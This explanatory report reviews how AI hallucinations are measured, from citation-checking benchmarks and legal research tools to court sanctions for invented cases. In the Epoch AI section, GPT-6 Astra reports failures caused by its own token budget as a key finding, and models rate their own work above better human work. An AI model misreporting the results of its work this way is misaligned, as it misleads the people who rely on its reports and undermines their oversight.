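| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge is good at deciding whether a source exists. On content, it disagrees with people about one time in eight, while people disagree with each other about one time in thirteen, mostly over whether a source must state a point explicitly or only make it clear. The judge's 3-point lead over the OpenAI model on content amounts to only about four claims, so it is weak evidence that reading full texts works better than a good search agent. Its 6-point lead over SAFE is a little more reliable, and in about half of the cases behind that lead, SAFE had seen too little of the source.

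The judge sometimes rejects real sources and accepts unsupported claims. It rejected a real physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record gave 637–645. In a legal reply, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited case doesn't state.

Errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge gets 12% of supported claims wrong and 12% of unsupported ones. If r is the true share of unsupported claims, the measured rate is

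$$0.88\,r + 0.12\,(1 - r) = 0.12 + 0.76\,r$$

A measured rate of 30% would then mean a true rate of about 24%, and a measured 84% would mean about 95%. Opus 4.5's drop with search would be larger than reported. An error of this size couldn't produce the main findings, but it could easily reverse the order of two models that score a few points apart.

For law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. Fan and colleagues don't report agreement figures for medicine, where several models had their highest rates.

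### Why the rates are so high

Without web search, GPT-5 models can have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, while GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8% on HalluHard. The rates differ so much because the tests involve different tasks, not because the model got worse.

Every message in HalluHard instructs the model to cite a source for its factual statements. A model without search has to produce those sources from memory, including any page numbers. In Naboulsi's experiment on older open models, such an instruction sharply raised the share of answers with a bad citation. A chat model that explains a point of law without citing anything can't fail this part of the test.

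The marking is also strict. In the instructions for legal claims, one wrong detail in a citation fails the whole reference, and a description that the source only partly supports fails on content. A true statement whose citation gives the wrong year therefore counts as a hallucination. A hallucination rate of 30% means the cited sources did not support 30% of the checked claims as written, but some of those claims will be true.

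The choice of topics raises the rate further. Half of the research questions come from papers that few people have cited, where the theory of rare facts predicts the most errors. The effect is milder in programming, where most models invented the least in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. Someone who asks about mainstream topics should expect lower rates than these, because the test is closer to a specialist's questions about a narrow topic.

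However, the judge checks only claims that have a citation, so it doesn't count unsupported statements that cite no source.

### Medical answers

Two years before *HalluHard*, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) described SourceCheckup, an automated system that applies a similar method to medicine. It writes questions, collects the models' answers with their sources, and scores the answers in two ways. Statement-level support is the share of statements supported by at least one source in the same answer. Response-level support is the share of answers in which every statement is supported.

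The share of answers that are fully supported can be far lower than the share of statements that are supported. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has a 60% chance of being fully supported (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and one with twenty has a 36% chance. The share of supported statements is relevant to a patient who acts on one statement, but a doctor who pastes the whole answer into a leaflet needs the share of fully supported answers. According to a summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when models retrieved their sources.

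The statement-level measure is more lenient than HalluHard's in one respect. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited a different one for it.

A newer design is meant to make checking easier for the user too. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares fourteen models from six companies on 222 invented clinical questions that can be answered from four clinical guidelines. The models must back their claims with word-for-word quotes from the guidelines. An ordinary program can then check whether a quote appears in the guideline, but a language model is still needed to judge whether it supports the whole claim. A doctor who wants to check the answer can read a sentence or two instead of a guideline.

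### Counting invented references

A simpler kind of study checks only whether the references exist. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) examines six short literature reviews on mental health that GPT-4o wrote in June 2025. Linardon requested at least 20 citations in each. GPT-4o wrote one general review and one review of digital treatments for each of depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

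The researchers looked up all 176 references, first in Google Scholar and then in other databases. If they found nothing, they checked the journal issue where the article should have been. They counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an actual publication, even if some details were wrong.

GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references (20%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained a mistake, so only 77 (44% of the total) were both real and correct. The mistakes were most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that links to an article. Invented references usually had DOIs too, and 21 of these 33 DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A working link therefore doesn't show that a reference is real unless the title of the linked article also matches.

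| Disorder | Invented references | Correct, among the real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

(The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34, which is a misprint.)

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three disorders, so the pattern fits the idea that models invent more references on topics with less training data. The evidence that narrower questions lead to more invented references is weaker. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in the specialised review and 17% in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review was worse (32% against 24%). Each figure comes from a single reply, and a second attempt at the same prompt might have given a different result.

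*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a similar count in neurocritical care, also found differences between topics. It presents these differences as a hypothesis to test, because a single specialist chose the ten topics.

Linardon's 20% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is now out of date, as is Walters and Wilder's count for the earlier ChatGPT. Walters and Wilder also tested GPT-4 in 2023 and found that it invented 18% of its references. The two studies used different topics and prompts, so they can't show whether GPT-4o was any better than GPT-4. Neither study measured content failures, since a reference that exists and has the right page numbers passes even if the article is about something else.

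### Reports by research agents

Several companies now offer "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a multi-page report with citations. Since these agents work from pages they have found, fabrication should be rarer and misreading a more important source of error.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects some of the evidence and audits whether cited web addresses exist. In DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, which took 100 tasks from real use of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored lowest on citation quality (65%) and factual accuracy (68%). The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly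 comparable. For another system, about 85% of citations were correct, and most of the errors were inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources didn't make, rather than invented sources.

Dividing the work among these agents can also introduce errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one component plans the report, others write short research notes, and another turns the notes into the final text. Each note has its own numbered list of sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different document from source 3 in the next. If the writer component mixes them up, it can attach a correct statement to the wrong source. To find where a mistake began, human annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and the list of web addresses that the system verified.

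Asking a system to revise its report brings further risk. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds deep research agents unreliable at this over several turns. Its judge separates claims that the source contradicts from those with insufficient support, whereas HalluHard groups both into a single failure category. The distinction matters because a contradicted claim misleads the reader, but one with insufficient support may only need a better source.

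Long reports also contain many sentences without a citation, and most checkers skip them. *DEER* (2025) tries to check them too. If an uncited conclusion depends on a cited statement earlier in the report, *DEER* traces the conclusion back to that statement and tests it against the same source. This matters because conclusions are often uncited and are what a busy reader looks at first.

Even a claim that passes all these checks may rest on a poor source. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) found no benchmark that traced claims through their citations to the source passages and then assessed the reliability of the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source must suit the person asking. For example, a dose quoted accurately from a guideline for adults will be wrong for a child.

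## Specialists grading answers in their own field

A paediatrician would catch an adult dose in an answer about a child, because doctors read an answer with the patient in mind. Specialists can also notice when an answer leaves something out, such as a deadline next week, or buries one urgent point under five routine ones.

A reply to a legal question can name the right doctrine but apply it wrongly, or reach a defensible conclusion but leave out a material issue. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells research tools to lawyers, points out that an answer key covers such faults only if its author foresaw them. Many test designers therefore use a rubric, for which specialists list in advance what a good answer must contain and a grader ticks off each item. This catches the omissions the specialists expected, but a grader who only follows the list may still miss unlisted faults.

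### Blind grading and agreement between graders

Graders who know that a machine wrote an answer may judge it more harshly or more leniently, so researchers try to hide the answer's source. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a 2025 test built from tasks in 44 occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that experts compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. They could consider structure, style and format, as a client would. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

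A grader who distrusts AI can act on that distrust even in a blind test if an answer's style reveals who wrote it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed twelve programmers pairs of answers to programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, in the same fonts and layout. The programmers identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They went by its formal language, tidy structure and length, and sometimes by errors that no person would make.

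Researchers also have two or more people grade the same answers independently. The raw share of matching verdicts can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If the two graders agreed on 91% of the answers and p_e were 0.82, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5.

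For the main part of their study, Kabir and colleagues graded ChatGPT's answers themselves, sentence by sentence. Two of them started with 24 labels, and their agreement was only 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa. They discussed their disagreements, merged some labels and redefined others. With the resulting 19 labels, they reached 0.83 on 20 new answers. Part of that rise must come from the simpler labels. The two then divided the remaining answers between them, so most of the published verdicts are one person's judgement. The grading took about 216 hours of work, which helps explain why studies like this are rarely large.

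### Programming answers in 2023

Kabir and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They chose a balance of popular and obscure, old and new, and conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. They checked each reply against the accepted answer on the site and against documentation and tutorials, and found at least one error in 52% of the replies.

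| Type of error | What went wrong | Share of the incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | ChatGPT misunderstood the question | 54% |
| Factual | It stated something untrue, such as a link that doesn't exist | 36% |
| Code | The example didn't work or gave the wrong output | 28% |
| Terminology | It used a wrong term, such as "perl" as a heading for Python code | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers had several kinds of error.

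Conceptual errors are the most common kind and the hardest to catch by checking facts. One user asked why the file upload area of a web page wasn't showing. The fault was in the page's interface, and a human programmer suggested adding an id to the input field. ChatGPT gave advice about setting the file path and finding the file on the computer, which might have been correct but wouldn't have helped this user.

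Errors were more common on the least-viewed questions (58%) than on the most-viewed ones (45%), as the theory of rare facts would predict. These figures can't be compared with a human error rate, because the accepted human answers were part of the standard for judging errors.

Kabir and colleagues asked twelve programmers, eleven of them students, to pick out ChatGPT's answers and rate how correct each answer was. The programmers had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers to questions from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. They could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the programmers said the thorough, readable explanations had made these answers seem right.

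The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had got five of the eight questions wrong, so about 62% of these answers would have been wrong if the programmers had chosen at random. With only about 20 choices, 77% is within the range of chance. It does show that the programmers didn't prefer these answers because they were correct. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference to how often people missed errors, but with only twelve participants, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

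The 52% figure applies to 2023, and GPT-3.5 is now far out of date. Current coding agents run the programs they write, which exposes many of these errors.

### Legal research tools sold as reliable

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling AI tools to lawyers. Each tool searches the company's own legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

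Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones that went badly. (Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from this set.)

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from practice papers for the bar exam |
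| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

Graders with legal expertise judged each reply by hand. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for its key claims. They counted it as accurate only if it was correct and its sources were valid.

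| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | just over 1 in 6 | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI gave nearly four accurate answers for every hallucinated one, while Ask Practical Law AI gave about one. Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, which kept its hallucination rate down. It searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, so it often lacked the relevant law. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to include something false.

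One of the Westlaw replies concerned whether a borrower who obtained a loan by fraud returns "any part" of the loan money when the bank takes the collateral, such as a house. The tool answered yes and said the Supreme Court had established this in Robers v. United States. The case is real and deals with this issue, but the court held the opposite. It ruled that "any part" refers to the property the bank lost, which was money, not the collateral.

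Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when it described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land. It cited Byrd v. State but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case. In other replies, the tools presented a litigant's argument as the court's ruling, or relied on a decision that a higher court had overturned. Someone has to read the case and know how courts rank to find such errors.

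The vendors used narrower definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another meant plausible answers that are "completely false". LexisNexis's advertisement is accurate in that its links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that answered every question with a link to Brown v. Board of Education, the school segregation case, would be free of hallucinations by this standard. Thomson Reuters could fairly object that Ask Practical Law AI covers too little for general research, but the company marketed the underlying database for that purpose.

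All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also favours the tools, because GPT-4 had no database to search and its instructions discouraged it from abstaining. To make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, Magesh and colleagues had instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

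The grading was also lenient about incomplete answers. An answer counted as correct if what it said was right, even if it did not fully address the question, so a reply that gave the general rule but omitted an exception could pass.

To check the grading, another person regraded 48 replies using only the written instructions and agreed with the original verdict on 41 (85%). Kappa was 0.77, which implies about 37% agreement by chance alone. With 202 questions, the sampling error on Westlaw's hallucination rate is 6 or 7 percentage points either way, so its gap from Lexis+ AI is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 22 false-premise questions, the error can be as large as 20 points, which is too large to detect small differences.

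Magesh and colleagues ran the questions between March and May 2024, and the journal accepted their article in March 2025. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The rates they measured don't show how these products perform now, but a link to a real case still doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

### Legal work with no partial credit

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, takes a stricter approach in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Models produce finished documents instead of answering questions. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a fictional example, the purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model has to read eight major contracts and some related documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric for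 the memo has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. The memo passes only if it meets all 57. According to Harvey, the rubrics, which experts wrote, imitate the way partners and clients scrutinize work.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies this method to 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Version 1.1 adds a check for hallucinations, because Harvey found in its studies with legal professionals that they strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A document with even one material hallucination gets no credit, however many criteria it meets.

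| Model | Score | Share of criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

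These are the results at each model's maximum effort, except for Grok 4.7, which ran at the setting called "xhigh".

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model near the top of the leaderboard, so an ordinary rubric score would have put it first. It also averaged more than one and a half material hallucinations per task. Astra for Law failed about four tasks in five, mainly because its documents missed at least one thing the rubric requires. Hallucinations can explain very few of those failures, since it had only about one material hallucination for every 33 tasks.

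A model can meet 94% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because the rubrics are long. If each of 57 criteria had an independent 94.4% chance of being met, only about 4% of documents would meet them all. Astra for Law does better than that, so either its misses are concentrated in certain tasks or most rubrics are shorter. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which allows one or two misses and may be more useful to a lawyer who plans to revise the draft anyway.

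Specialists wrote the rubrics, but three language models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the answers. Artificial Analysis averages their verdicts and found that they barely favoured their own work. But long rubrics magnify small grading errors. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of criteria would reject 44% of perfect memos graded on 57 criteria, since 0.99⁵⁷ is about 0.56. The best models may therefore be somewhat better than their scores indicate. The order at the top is also uncertain, because Astra for Law leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only about seven tasks.

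Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, now has a similar test for programming called FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis describes it as 132 tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer (a person responsible for the project) would accept the change. Kabir and colleagues asked only whether an answer contained an error, while a maintainer may also reject working code because it duplicates something or will be hard to maintain.

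### Omissions and false statements in medicine and finance

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, on subjects ranging from emergency referrals to global health. A criterion can require the reply to send the patient to hospital. A reply that explained the symptoms accurately but left this out would lose credit, whereas a check of its individual claims would miss the omission.

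Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, has published figures that partly separate omissions from false statements. Its report, "Artificial Authority", is the source of a widely quoted claim that AI chatbots fail on 57% of financial questions. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, covering subjects such as mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The 57% figure is the average for 17 of the models and excludes one that its developer had retired.

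An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. "Failed" therefore doesn't mean "false", as the breakdown of the failures makes clear:

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
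| Gave out-of-date regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

The last column is each share multiplied by the 57% failure rate. On these figures, models left out something required in nearly a third of all answers and invented a rule in about one in thirty. Omissions can do as much damage as inventions. For example, someone who gets a correct account of a tax allowance without the deadline for claiming it may lose the money. But an incomplete answer can also be a useful start, and a headline describing all of these answers as wrong obscures the difference between leaving something out and making something up.

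The failure rate also depends heavily on the question and the model. On general questions that needed no calculation, 54% of answers passed, compared with 12% on questions with several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, passing 61% of the time, but it failed 67% of the hard questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst of the free models, failed 82% of the time.

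Randall doesn't say whether financial advisers or software marked the answers, which matters when a pass depends on completeness. Saturn sells to financial advisers, whom people might replace with chatbots, so it had a commercial reason to choose a demanding standard. That doesn't make the standard wrong, since a professional adviser has to mention deadlines too.

Surge AI had former traders, bankers and risk managers test three leading models on more than 200 finance scenarios they had written. The specialists reported systematic failures in calculation, regulatory compliance and basic file handling, the last of which text-only questions can't test.

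### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has graded models on work its own staff do. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (outlined in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

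*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

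Graders needed to know the field to catch mistakes such as one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the write-up against the data would have confirmed the percentage, but only someone who understood the experiment would see that GPT-6 Astra's choice of token budget had caused the failures.

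Other judgements depended more on taste. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and got back a cluttered chart, while its own designer produced a clean one. Epoch's staff are best placed to judge what Epoch wants, but another organisation might have accepted Fable's chart.

The choice of tasks also makes the results look worse for the models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping each task once a model can do it leaves only tasks that models fail.

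Both leading models had successors within weeks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two new ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could account for much of the 17-point gap, but a gap that large suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which model does better work for a particular employer.

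In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to save money by replacing specialist graders with models. Artificial Analysis found little favouritism among its three legal judges, but those judges grade only models' work, so the comparison would not reveal a shared preference for machine-written work over a lawyer's.

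## Errors recorded in courts, journals and live products

Researchers testing a system decide in advance which answers to check, but in ordinary use an error is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. Courts have the most detailed records of these errors because lawyers have a reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, and judges explain their punishments in writing.

### Invented cases in legal briefs

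The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

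Three years later, the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) dealt with a similar brief. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western United States.) Three people had asked the court to review the refusal of their asylum claims. Their lawyer, Mike Singh Sethi, filed two briefs with these problems, among others:

| What the briefs cited | What the court found |
|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", on reports about conditions in a country | No such case |
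| "Lay v. Holder", on statements from absent witnesses | No such case |
| A quotation from *Kamalthas v. INS* | A real case that doesn't contain the words |
| *Zahedi v. INS*, on affidavits | A real case that doesn't discuss affidavits |

The government's lawyers did not point out the two invented cases in their answering brief. Both sides then asked the court to decide without a hearing, but it refused. Sethi's colleague William Rounds found the invented cases, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed, while preparing for the hearing.

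Sethi told the court that the two citations were "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Both cases are real, but neither supports his points. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding it was possible. He also revealed that someone without a law licence had written the briefs, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in them. The court then found five citations to nonexistent cases in Sethi's briefs for two other appeals, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again. Both lawyers eventually accepted that AI had probably caused the errors.

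The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, ABA Journal reports in *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. According to a forum post by adversecounsel (2026), *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs*, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury for the next two years whether AI helped with a filing, name the tool and confirm that the signer checked the citations. The court said that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty, and that it was not punishing the use of AI. The clients had already won their appeal.

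The judges distinguished fabrications, such as invented cases and quotations, from inaccuracies, in which a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Inaccuracies are roughly what researchers call content failures. The Ninth Circuit believes they may be more dangerous in the long run, because a reader often has to study the cited case to find them.

A brief in another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, contained errors of both kinds. Chief Judge Elrod's order in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real cases, and five other serious misstatements. One of the five was a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when the decision had upheld it. The court fined the lawyer who filed the brief $2,500. She said she had learned of the errors from the court's list, three months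 after filing.

Opponents catch some errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the claimant noticed that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what courts had decided. But an opponent may be making the same mistake. According to the law firm Steptoe, both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* cited cases that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

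### What the count of court cases can show

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. The database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches and uses software to extract and label the details. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

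Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though in some of the decisions nobody confirmed the use of AI. Each entry is therefore a decision, not necessarily a punishment, and most entries don't involve lawyers.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave an amount of money, which could be a fine or the other side's legal fees, the median was $3,000. Only 117 entries identified the AI tool. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers.

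The American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Judge Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse. Since then the worldwide figures have begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models, which fits Queen and Zou's results.

Some of the fall may disappear as older decisions reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but on 23 November it held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

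Even a complete count would not be an error rate. The number of recorded cases is a product of four quantities:

$$\text{recorded cases} = F \times e \times d \times w$$

The number of cases in the database depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of them contain false material, how often someone notices it, and how often a noticed error leads to a written decision. Nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate. That number is probably growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and fewer cases appear, the error rate may be falling faster than the count suggests.

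But d may be falling too. Suppose 1,000 filings cite an invented case and courts catch half of them, which gives 500 records. Better models replace 600 of the invented cases with real cases that don't support the point. If courts still catch half of the remaining 400 but only a tenth of the 600, the number of records falls to 200 + 60 = 260, although 1,000 filings still contain false material. Invented citations were the most common error in court incidents up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space, but they are also the easiest to find.

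Other harmful mistakes would not count as hallucinations. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which AI-written briefs sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A client could lose a case this way without any judge having a reason to mention AI. Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem and that there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about invented citations, but the database is much weaker evidence about these less visible errors.

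### Who has to check a legal filing

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must check a tool's output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Managers of law firms must set clear policies on the use of generative AI, as Vaquill notes. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities and courts make the binding rules.

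In court, whoever signs a filing is mainly responsible for it, even if an assistant or a program wrote it. Supervisors can also be responsible. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal because existing rules already required accurate filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court system that amended its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

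There is little evidence that any of this prevents errors. American cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold in the year after Opinion 512 appeared, but AI use also grew, so the opinion may still have prevented some. Publicity didn't stop the errors either. Simon Willison had hoped that *Mata* would deter other professionals, but two years later, writing about *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that hope naive (Willison, 2025).

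Internal policies have failed too. Sethi's firm had banned generative AI and told its writers to check every citation, but the lawyers who reviewed the briefs did not normally check citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee filed quotations that did not exist. When told, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. These examples show that a policy can fail, but a firm whose policy worked would never appear in such a record.

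Penalties give opposing lawyers a reason to check for false citations. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Invented references in research and consulting

Peer reviewers judge a paper's argument and experiments, and seldom look up every reference. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In January 2026 it reported finding at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them, or roughly 1%. Its software flags references that it can't match to anything online, and a person then checks them. GPTZero had earlier found more than 50 invented references among 300 papers submitted to another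 conference, ICLR 2026.

Unlike the court database, the NeurIPS scan has a known total, but it looked only for references that don't exist, not for content failures. The company also benefits from finding a problem its product can detect. The conference replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true, but a wrong reference shows that nobody checked it before publication.

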